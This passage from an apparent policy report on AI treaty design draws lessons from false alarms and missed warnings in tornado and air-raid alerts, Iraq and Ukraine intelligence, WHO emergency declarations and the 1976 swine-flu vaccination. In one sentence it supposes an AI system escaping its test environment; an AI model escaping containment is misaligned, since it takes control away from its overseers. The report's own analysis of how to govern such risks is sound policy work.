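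An expert body would have some influence over which description governments chose. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent because transparency can reduce scepticism. However, the survey gives no evidence that people who saw false alarms as reasonable were more likely to act on the next warning.

After a near miss, people can also wrongly conclude that they will be safe the next time. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 868 people who had not acted on a warning said that previous experience had led them to think they were in no danger, compared with 459 who said they had doubted the alert.

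A narrow escape can make people react more strongly to later warnings. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes a six-year-old who began to panic at sirens after a blast hit her apartment. If an AI system escaped from its test environment and did no damage, governments could disagree about whether this proved that the danger was real or that escapes are harmless.

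### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Tornado warnings are rare in any one place. Ukrainians have had far more experience with alarms. More than 40,000 sirens sounded in about the first two years of the full-scale war, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why some in Ukraine don't seek shelter during air raid alerts*.

Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 alerts from a phone app that the government helped to develop. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, describes the location data, which came from 17 million devices, or about 60% of Ukraine's connected population. People can't predict when alerts will come, so a sudden change in movement just after an alert is very probably a response to it.

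People moved quickly towards shelter after an alert, but this response weakened as the months passed. The change in their phones' altitude also shrank, which suggests fatigue. If people had moved less only because they had found shelters closer to home, their phones should still have changed altitude as much when they went down to the basement.

Ipsos (2023), the polling company where Polyak works, says that the public's response and the government's communications prevented as many as 35–45% of casualties in the first few months of the war. Polyak later said that people's growing reluctance to shelter, which began after three or four months, may have increased civilian casualties by 10–15%, according to a transcript from USAGM, the US agency for international broadcasting. Both figures depend on estimating what would have happened if people had behaved differently, which nobody could observe.

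The study is strong evidence that people respond to alerts, but weaker evidence about why they respond less over time. Much else changed between March and September 2022, including the weather, the front line and who was still living in each city. An alert also covers a wide area, while a missile lands in one place or is shot down. Someone who hears hundreds of alerts and sees few strikes may correctly learn that the danger during any one alert is small, and decide not to spend the night in a cold basement. That would be a reasonable judgement about the probability of harm, though the word "fatigue" makes it sound like a weakness.

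People can also stop responding to alarms that are true. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) used data from 580,000 phones to study responses to alerts during the wildfires that killed 137 people around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. Within 90 minutes of the first evacuation alert, the number of phones connected to the network in the warned areas fell by about 80%. The first alert of the next day had no visible effect overall, although the fires were real. Many people may already have left by then, and fire damage to the phone network could explain part of the first drop.

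Many people also left areas that had received no alert. At the peak, poorer districts outside the warned zone had roughly 64% fewer phones than normal, and richer ones about 90% fewer. Tighter rules under an AI treaty could likewise affect companies they don't cover, if those companies' investors took the change as a sign of what the expert body would do next.

### Governments that doubted a true warning

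In the case closest to a treaty, governments received the warning. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, and the British government made similar claims. The two countries invaded Iraq in March. American-led inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons.

In late 2021 the same two governments warned their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The allies could see the Russian troops in satellite pictures, but some, including France and Germany, doubted that President Putin would order a full invasion. He did so on 24 February 2022. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv that day and had to leave by road.

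French officials mainly attributed their mistake to misjudging Russia. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much and that Russia had other options. There had also been a false alarm in the spring of 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine but did not invade.

Other people talking about the doubters mentioned Iraq more often than the doubters themselves did. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, acknowledged to the Security Council on 17 February 2022 that some people questioned the American information because earlier intelligence had proved wrong. François Heisbourg, who had long advised French officials, said afterwards that they considered American intelligence open to political manipulation. Governments may understate the effect of Iraq when they explain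 their own doubts, because they would rather admit to misreading an enemy than to distrusting an ally.

Countries' reactions to the 2022 warning about Ukraine don't fit a simple cry-wolf effect. Britain had gone to war over the false claims about Iraq, and the three Baltic states had publicly backed the American case, yet all four were among the readiest to believe the new warning. The false alarm may have taught France and Germany, which had opposed the Iraq war, that they were right to doubt Washington, or they may have judged both cases on their merits. Britain also had its own intelligence on Russia and could see much of what the Americans saw, while most other allies received the conclusions without the sources behind them.

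Some who doubted the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine also had reasons to hope it was wrong. Germany was waiting to open a new gas pipeline from Russia. In January 2022 President Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and harming Ukraine's economy. When American press reports named 16 February as a likely date for the attack, he declared it a day of national unity. Russia invaded eight days after that date. An expert body that predicted a dangerous capability by a certain month would run the same risk of looking wrong if the capability arrived shortly afterwards.

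### From households to treaty parties

Both experiments and field studies have found that false alarms can reduce the response to later warnings, but the field evidence is less consistent. One reason may be that LeClerc's students learned each night whether the alarm had been false, while nobody tells American households how often their warnings fail. Many households greatly underestimate the false alarm rate, which probably limits the effect of false alarms on their response to NWS warnings. Governments in a treaty would be more like the students, because they would know of every alarm and officials who opposed a tightening would remind them of the false ones.

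The findings on missed dangers are harder to compare. In the online experiment on seasonal forecasts, people who had seen many missed dangers paid more for protection, while Ripberger and colleagues found that misses lowered trust in the forecasters. Both findings can be true if people protect themselves more but rely less on official advice. After a missed trigger, governments might impose their own limits and give less weight to the expert body's advice.

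The average effects in these studies can't be applied directly to a treaty with few members. If 10% fewer households take shelter, the others are as safe as before, but if one of two governments stops believing the alarms, the treaty can't be tightened. Suppose a false alarm lowers each government's chance of approving the next justified tightening from 90% to 81%. With two governments that must both agree, the chance of approval falls from 81% to 66%. In a fifteen-member council that decides by majority, it stays above 99%. These figures assume that members decide independently, which they wouldn't if they voted in blocs, but a small cry-wolf effect matters most when every party has a veto.

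The motives for ignoring a warning also differ greatly. People who ignore a tornado warning gain only a little time and put mainly themselves and their families at risk. A government that ignored an AI alarm would let its companies keep working, while the danger would fall on every country. It could also cite an old false alarm to justify itself, whether or not it had lost any trust in the warnings. Better accuracy alone would not solve this problem, because one mistake would be enough of an excuse.

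Giving every party access to the evidence would help more. The laboratory participants who could check an alarm were less likely to ignore it, and Britain, which could check the American claims about Russia, believed them. Access works best when the dispute is over facts, such as whether test answers leaked into a model's training data. In early 2022, governments looking at the same troops still disagreed about what would happen next, and governments looking at the same test scores could also disagree about what a model trained next year would be able to do.

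## Case reports: the WHO's emergency declarations

The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of outside experts. This power comes from the International Health Regulations, whose 197 parties include almost every government. Since the current Regulations took effect in 2007, WHO has convened such committees for 12 events and declared nine emergencies, according to *Ebola* (2026), a Nigerian news report from Tribune Online. Critics have accused WHO of a false alarm over influenza in 2009 and of missed triggers over Ebola in 2014 and Covid-19 in 2020.

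### How a declaration works

A government that finds a possible emergency on its territory must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the Director-General thinks there is an emergency, he or she consults the government concerned. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General decides after hearing the committee's views, and neither the government nor the committee can veto the decision.

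The Regulations define an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. They set no threshold for how likely or how deadly the spread must be, which gives the Director-General nearly as much discretion as the undefined "security risk" in MIRI's drafts. The Director-General also chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state.

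A declaration is in effect an advisory trigger, because it obliges other states to do very little. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening, quarantine and trade, but the Regulations define these as non-binding advice. A state may go further than WHO recommends if no less restrictive measure would protect its people equally well. If its measure holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, the state must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but can't compel it to.

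Still, a declaration frees WHO to share information about the outbreak that it would otherwise have to keep confidential, and donors often take it as a signal to release money. Since September 2025, a declaration has also obliged WHO to work on removing barriers to medicines and vaccines.

The state that reports an outbreak usually bears the first costs, as tourists cancel and neighbours close their borders. Governments therefore have a reason to play down outbreaks, and the WHO depends on them for information.

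### Influenza in 2009

In April 2009, laboratories in the United States and Canada identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in patients from California and Mexico. Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first emergency under the Regulations on 25 April, when there were about 25 confirmed cases and reports of hundreds of severe pneumonia cases in Mexico.

WHO also had a six-phase scale for influenza. Phase 5 meant sustained spread in at least two countries in one of WHO's regions, and phase 6 meant that the virus was also spreading in a second region. The scale measured how far the virus had spread, but not how many patients it killed. Chan moved to phase 5 on 29 April. At WHO's annual assembly in May, ministers from countries including Britain, Japan and China asked her to consider severity before declaring phase 6. She declared it on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000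 cases and 144 deaths, and said she expected the pandemic to be moderate.

Britain and Germany had signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. The Regulations did not provide for this effect and WHO was not a party to the contracts, but its advice became a binding trigger for large purchases. An AI treaty's advisory findings could become binding triggers in the same way if insurers, investors or national laws referred to them.

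France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, enough to vaccinate about 47 million people twice. Trials then showed that one dose was enough for most people, and fewer than 6 million came forward. The government cancelled 50 million doses in January 2010. Poland bought none, because the manufacturers wanted the state to accept liability for side effects. Researchers in several countries later found that one vaccine, Pandemrix, had raised the risk of narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder, in children and teenagers.

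When Chan ended the emergency on 10 August 2010, WHO had counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. But few people who die of influenza get tested. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and her colleagues estimated about 284,000 deaths in the first year, 15 times the confirmed count, with a plausible range of 152,000 to 575,000. At the time, WHO attributed 250,000 to 500,000 deaths a year to ordinary influenza, so the total was not unusual. But the victims were much younger than in ordinary influenza, with about 80% under 65.

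The political argument was over before that estimate appeared. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health subcommittee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, accused drug companies of pushing WHO into declaring a false pandemic. The Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, held a hearing in January 2010 and in June endorsed a report by the British MP Paul Flynn, who criticised WHO and European governments for wasting public money, frightening people without good reason and making decisions in secret.

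Also in June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that experts who helped write WHO's earlier guidance on influenza had received money from companies that sold antiviral drugs and vaccines. WHO had not published these interests alongside the guidance. It was also keeping the names of the emergency committee's members secret, which it said protected them from lobbying. Outsiders therefore could not check the members' interests. Chan replied that commercial interests had never influenced her decisions.

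Critics also believed that WHO had rewritten its definition of a pandemic to fit a mild disease. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) describes the charge that new guidelines in April 2009 had dropped references to severity, which WHO denied. WHO had removed a phrase about enormous numbers of deaths from a web page, but its formal phases were already based on spread. The suspicion was understandable, since the change came only weeks before WHO declared a pandemic.

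WHO asked a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, to examine the response. Chan sent the committee's final report to member states in May 2011, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* that the reviewers found no evidence of malfeasance. They also concluded that WHO had not exaggerated the pandemic's severity, according to a summary by ECDC, the EU's disease-control agency.

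The reviewers accepted other criticisms. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, quotes press reports that they faulted WHO for failing to manage some committee members' conflicts of interest, even though those members had disclosed their ties to drug companies. They also faulted WHO for lacking a consistent way to measure severity. They thought secrecy about members' names was unsuitable for a committee that served for more than a year.

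The reviewers came from 24 countries and criticised WHO openly. But Chan had appointed them, as the Regulations require, so someone who suspected her of misconduct had little reason to accept their verdict. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by having someone other than the head of the expert body choose the reviewers.

### Ebola in 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a small boy who fell ill in a Guinean village in December 2013. The WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating patients there, warned on 31 March that the epidemic was unprecedented because it had reached so many places. A WHO spokesman replied the next day that it was still relatively small. On 21 June, MSF said the epidemic was out of control, with patients in more than 60 places across Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

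Chan convened an emergency committee on 6 August and declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after WHO had announced the outbreak. By then, reported cases had nearly tripled since MSF's June warning, from about 600 to 1,711, and 932 people had died. The epidemic eventually reached about 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths.

Nobody can say how many people an earlier declaration would have saved. The largest foreign deployments did not begin until September, when the United States promised 3,000 troops and the UN set up an emergency mission. If governments had responded just as slowly to a declaration in June, help would have arrived only weeks earlier.

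In 2015, WHO asked a panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, to explain the delay. The panel called the delay significant and unjustifiable. It found that WHO staff had sent urgent warnings in May and June, but senior leaders either had not received them or had not grasped their importance. Those leaders had been reluctant to challenge the affected governments and had hoped to manage the crisis through diplomacy. The panel also criticized other states, many of which had never built the disease surveillance the Regulations require. Nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended.

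### Did the criticism of 2009 delay the alarm in 2014?

Many commentators have linked the two episodes, arguing that WHO's leaders were slow over Ebola because critics had punished them for acting quickly over influenza. This would differ from the usual cry-wolf effect because it would make the people who raise the alarm more hesitant, rather than making their audience less responsive. An expert body that reacted this way could miss a trigger even if every government still trusted it.

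Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Chan led WHO in both episodes, and Keiji Fukuda, who defended WHO at the Council of Europe hearing in 2010, was in charge of health security in 2014. Both had good reason to remember the criticism of the earlier alarm.

Leaked WHO emails and memos, reported by the Associated Press in March 2015, suggest another explanation. In early June 2014, two months before Chan declared an emergency, senior officials discussed doing so but worried that it would anger the affected governments, damage those countries' economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. One memo warned Chan that governments might see a declaration as a hostile act. The AP did not list fear of repeating the 2009 criticism among the reasons. That is only weak evidence against the theory, because officials may not write down a motive that embarrasses them, but no senior official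 appears to have confirmed that motive in an interview either.

Chan's handling of polio is harder to reconcile with a general fear of raising alarms. On 5 May 2014, while Ebola was spreading in West Africa, she declared an emergency over polio after only 68 cases worldwide that year. But governments had been trying to eradicate polio for a quarter of a century, so she ran little risk of ridicule.

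WHO was also short of money, having cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. Fineberg's reviewers had recommended an emergency fund that WHO could draw on at once, but five years after H1N1 Fineberg knew of no steps to create one, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. Criticism of WHO over H1N1 may have made some governments less generous, although the 2008 financial crisis would have reduced the budget anyway.

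Experience with earlier Ebola outbreaks also misled WHO's staff. Those outbreaks had all died out, and the largest, in Uganda in 2000, had about 425 cases. Someone judging the 2014 outbreak by that record would have expected it to end soon.

The criticism of 2009 may have contributed, but the best-documented cause is the wish to avoid offending governments. The distinction matters for treaty design because an expert body can counter its own timidity, for example by agreeing on an action threshold in advance, but can do much less about governments that control its access to the evidence. Under MIRI's US–China draft, the staff would have to raise alarms about companies in two countries that can each veto the staff's decisions.

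### Covid-19 in January 2020

WHO picked up reports of an unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan as Director-General, convened an emergency committee on 22 January. Its members were split almost evenly and met again the next day without resolving the disagreement. WHO then knew of 584 cases and 17 deaths, all of the deaths in China. Tedros said there was an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

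The committee met again on 30 January. Nearly all the members favoured declaring an emergency, and Tedros declared one that day. WHO now knew of 7,834 cases, including 98 in 18 countries outside China. The count had grown 13-fold in a week, although part of the increase came from more testing. A week's delay would probably matter less for an AI expert body, because even at the UN panel's faster estimate, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would take about 15 months to grow 13-fold.

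The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged in May 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020. It was more critical of governments, and called February a lost month because most countries waited to see what would happen. Many began to act only after Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, when 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases. The word "pandemic" had no legal force under the Regulations. The highest alarm WHO could raise was the emergency declaration, which governments had largely ignored.

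An earlier declaration might therefore have changed little. In terms of the action threshold, WHO's alarm averted only a small share of the loss because governments did little in response. The panel proposed that WHO apply the precautionary principle to future declarations and publish information about outbreaks without waiting for a government's approval.

### Levels of alert

The members who hesitated on 22 and 23 January could only advise for or against declaring an emergency, and they advised WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Stocking's panel had made a similar proposal in 2015. With only one level, uncertain experts must either overstate the danger or leave governments without any formal warning. An intermediate level would make it easier to act early, much as a provisional tightening does.

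WHO's old influenza scale had the opposite weakness. It had six levels, but governments had tied expensive contracts to the top one. In 2013, WHO replaced it with a simpler scale and advised governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

WHO's member states amended the Regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024. They added a level above the ordinary emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". It applies only to communicable diseases, and the Director-General declares it by the same procedure. The disease must meet four conditions:

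1. It has spread widely across several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and better-coordinated international action that involves all parts of government and society.

The second and third conditions answer one complaint from 2009, since a mild virus could not qualify just by spreading. The states created a stronger alarm for the worst cases, but they rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of an emergency. This left the Director-General with no formal way to warn of a danger that might become an emergency. A committee as divided as the one in January 2020 would still have to advise either declaring an emergency or not declaring one.

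The amended text also requires the Director-General to share the committee's composition and views with all states, along with the evidence behind any recommendations, and then to publish this information. Secrecy like that of 2009 would now break the rules. MIRI's drafts contain no similar requirement.

### States that opted out

Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. Amendments adopted in 2022 cut the period for rejecting future changes from 18 months to 10, so that new rules could take effect sooner. The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most parties, but eleven had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

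Seven of the eleven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. The shorter deadline led them to refuse formally, when they might have consented if given more time. An AI treaty designed so that limits change quickly by default could run into the same difficulty, especially with democracies whose legislatures must approve new obligations.

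Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons, mainly a belief that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). It is unclear what the Director-General's declaration of a pandemic emergency would mean for a state that has not accepted the new level.

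The United States has since left WHO. President Trump cited WHO's handling of Covid-19 among his reasons when he ordered the withdrawal in January 2025. WHO's critics in Washington mainly accused it of being too slow and too trusting of China, so a state can leave over a missed trigger as well as a false alarm.

### Recommendations that expire

WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, by up to three months at a time. They can't continue past the second annual assembly after the declaration. The Director-General can also end them early, and an affected state can propose ending them early. These rules date from the 2005 revision of the Regulations and resemble a sunset clause combined with a reversal clause.

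The limit has not worked for polio. The second assembly after that declaration met in May 2015, but WHO was still renewing its recommendations in 2025. Each time, a committee concluded that polio remained an emergency, and the Director-General extended them. The committee may well have been right, since polio was still spreading. But a sunset clause limits a measure only if someone other than its supporters decides whether to renew it. The Director-General both appoints the committee and makes the final decision, so the council vote in MIRI's drafts is a stronger check.

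| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | In favour |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force in 2025 | In favour |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | In favour |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | In favour |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | In favour, after advising against it three times |
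| Covid-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | In favour, after a split a week earlier |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | Nine members against, six in favour |
| Mpox, new strain | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | In favour |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | 17 May 2026 | Still in force in early December 2026 | In favour, two days after the declaration |

Tedros has become more willing to act without his committee. In 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox against the advice of most members, and in 2026 he declared one before they met.

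### Ebola in 2026

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. The Congolese province of Ituri had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Two travellers from the DRC had tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other, with no apparent link between them. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than reported.

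Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee, according to Anderson's *WHO* (2026), a report for the news site Health Policy Watch. He relied on a paragraph of the International Health Regulations under which the Director-General first consults the affected government and then asks the committee about recommendations. Another paragraph of the same article lists the committee's advice among the things a Director-General must consider before deciding. The committee met on 19 May and agreed that there was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. Tedros issued formal recommendations on 22 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). This is close to MIRI's model of acting first and seeking approval afterwards, except that the committee could only advise.

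The declaration came early by the standards of 2014, with about 15% as many cases reported as when Chan acted, but it did not contain the epidemic. Tribune Online reports more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths in the DRC by 24 November. An early alarm is worth much less without the means to respond. The Bundibugyo virus had no licensed vaccine or treatment, and the outbreak was in a war zone. WHO verified at least 94 attacks on health services in the first six months.

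The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, nevertheless accused WHO of being a little late to identify the outbreak, according to Anderson. Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' own surveillance and doesn't replace it. WHO officials thought the virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months before the declaration. Local laboratories had tested samples, but their kits were designed for the more common Zaire strain and didn't detect this one. Samples then had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only Congolese laboratory that could identify it. Most of the delay therefore came before WHO had a decision to make. An AI expert body could be late for the same reason if it tested only for dangerous capabilities that researchers already knew about.

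The committee has met every 13 weeks since May, in time for the three-month renewals. After its August meeting, the Director-General kept the emergency in force without raising it to a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda's outbreak ended that month after 42 days without a new confirmed case, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026). The 42-day rule is the kind of test that Finke looked for in a treaty and rarely rated as both accurate and verifiable. Health officials can use it because the virus has a known maximum incubation period of 21 days, and two such periods without a case are good evidence that transmission has stopped. Nobody knows of a comparable waiting period for an AI danger.

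WHO advised every country against closing its borders, because travellers would switch to unmonitored crossings and the closures would hamper the response. The United States barred citizens of the DRC, Uganda and Sudan from entering anyway, according to Anderson. In his declaration, Tedros had thanked the Congolese and Ugandan governments for their frankness about the risk to other countries, but he could not stop those countries from imposing travel restrictions. A government whose own company had built a worrying AI model would face a similar choice about whether to report it, and would be more likely to do so early if the treaty limited how other states could respond.

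## Reviews of alarms later called false

People argued for years about whether the 2009 influenza alarm had been false, even though health officials could count infections after WHO's declarations. An expert body that lowered a compute threshold would have less evidence to judge by, because developers would never build the models its members feared. Researchers in several other fields have tried to tell false alarms from averted dangers, and have mostly succeeded where someone did not take the precaution and they could see the result.

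### How a precaution removes its own evidence

The prevention paradox arises in four steps:

1. Experts warn of a harm that will occur unless people act.
2. People act, at a visible cost.
3. The harm does not occur.
4. Critics conclude that the warning was wrong, defenders conclude that the precaution worked, and the outcome fits both accounts.

Bayes' rule gives the amount that anyone can learn from a quiet outcome. Suppose the chance of danger was p before anyone acted, a real danger would by now have caused a disaster if left alone, and the precaution had a chance e of preventing it. (In the theory section, e was the share of the loss that a tightening averts.) After a quiet outcome, the chance that the danger was real is

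p × e / (p × e + 1 − p).

In the earlier example, an alarm from the expert body's tests meant a 32% chance of danger. The table starts from that figure.

| Chance that the precaution would prevent the disaster | Chance that the danger was real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% (nobody acted) | 0% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 100% | 32% |

The weaker the precaution, the more strongly a quiet outcome suggests a false alarm. If the precaution was certain to work, a quiet outcome is no evidence of one. It never raises the chance of danger above the original 32%, so defenders of the alarm can't use it to show that they were right to worry. Critics who call it proof of a false alarm are assuming that the precaution was useless.

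Epidemiologists instead use "prevention paradox" to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part, as the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1981. Suppose 10 million people each have a 1-in-1,000 risk of a disease, and another 100,000 have a 1-in-50 risk. A treatment that halves everyone's risk would prevent about 5,000 cases in the large group and 1,000 in the small one, yet only one in 2,000 people in the large group would benefit. A compute cap would have this feature too, since most of the companies it restrained would have built harmless models. Doctors can measure a treatment's benefit by comparing treated and untreated people, but the parties to a treaty often have no unrestricted group for comparison.

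### Eighty-eight accusations

Critics of precautionary regulation have long said that it leads to many false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner (2013) checked the cases the critics cite. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 health and environmental cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm.

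They upheld an accusation of a false alarm if regulators had suspected a risk and imposed a measure against it, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the activity did not pose that risk. For this evidence they turned first to international scientific panels, then to national ones, and to journal articles only if no panel had reported.

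Four cases met both conditions. The counts below come from their published list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The dispute was about a trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
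| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner's figures show that critics have documented few false alarms, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The 88 cases are accusations of false alarm, mostly from a handful of books, so the 5% confirmed as false alarms is not the share of all regulations that were mistaken. Only 32 of the cases have a settled answer on whether the suspected risk existed, and in four of those, or one in eight, it did not. If every unsettled case involved a regulation and turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

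Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to the journal article behind the chapter, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He argued that it classified many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. By such criteria, he wrote, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why the article found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner later conceded that the classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently, but maintained that the number of false alarms would still be small. They published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

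The definition also excludes regulations against real but trivial risks, however expensive, and alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. For example, many British parents refused the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, although health agencies kept recommending it.

Another review, with a simpler standard, found far more false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University judged 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were not. Mazur included warnings whether or not a regulator had acted, and gave each a verdict. The two reviews disagree about the 1959 alarm over cranberries treated with a weedkiller. The Resources article lists it as false, while Hansen and Tickner call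 the evidence unsettled, probably mainly because the reviews use different standards of proof.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often valid than those from a government agent or a campaign group. Warnings that appeared on their own were more often valid than those that appeared amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. It is unclear how the finding about sources applies to a treaty, because an expert body's members would be scientists appointed by governments.

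Under Hansen and Tickner's standard, hardly any mistaken tightening of an AI treaty would count as a false alarm, because researchers would need high confidence that a model nobody built would have been harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, had put only one substance in its category for substances that probably do not cause it. Members of an AI expert body could expect most of their decisions to remain unsettled, so critics and defenders could each cite them as support.

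### A vaccine without an epidemic

The clearest of the four upheld cases began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new influenza virus and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. As far as anyone then knew, every new strain had led to a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that another was due soon. In March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

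The epidemic did not come. In December the government stopped the vaccinations because 107 people had reportedly developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of them had died. It affected between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 vaccinated people, and fewer than one in a million of the rest. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed and probably cost the government about as much as the vaccination programme.

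Everyone could tell that this alarm was false because swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even among the unvaccinated. Only 40 million of about 200 million Americans had received the vaccine, so the unvaccinated majority served as a comparison group.

The decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. A vaccination program that could halve such a loss would be worth $135 million if the chance of an epidemic was above 7%. The total cost, including state spending and the lawsuits, was closer to $224 million, which raises the threshold to about 11%. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

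But officials neglected a cheaper option. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus showed signs of spreading. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues reportedly discussed this during a break and rejected it because distributing the doses would take too long. The committee never properly discussed it. Storage would have worked partly like a provisional tightening. The government would still have paid for the vaccine at once, but it would have given the injections, and risked the side effects and lawsuits, only if the virus had spread.

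The other three cases took different courses. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a blight returned. It did, but it caused much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. In 1977 saccharin had to carry a warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but later research found that the mechanism was irrelevant to people. In 1968 the US government withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon after animal studies suggested harm. WHO declared irradiated food safe in 1981, and American regulators allowed irradiated spices in 1983.

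Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can quickly catch a false alarm. They could with swine flu, because it is clear within a season whether a virus has spread, but irradiated food took 13 to 15 years. An expert body might need only weeks to test whether a new AI model could break into power grids, but it might wait as long as the food industry did to learn whether AI was slowly damaging labour markets or elections.

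### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s consultants and officials were predicting failures in banks, power stations and lifts on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies rewrote software and replaced equipment at a cost of up to $500 billion worldwide. The date then passed with little trouble. In Australia and New Zealand, the worst failure reported in the first hour was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

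In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist Quiggin uses three comparisons to argue that most of this money was wasted.

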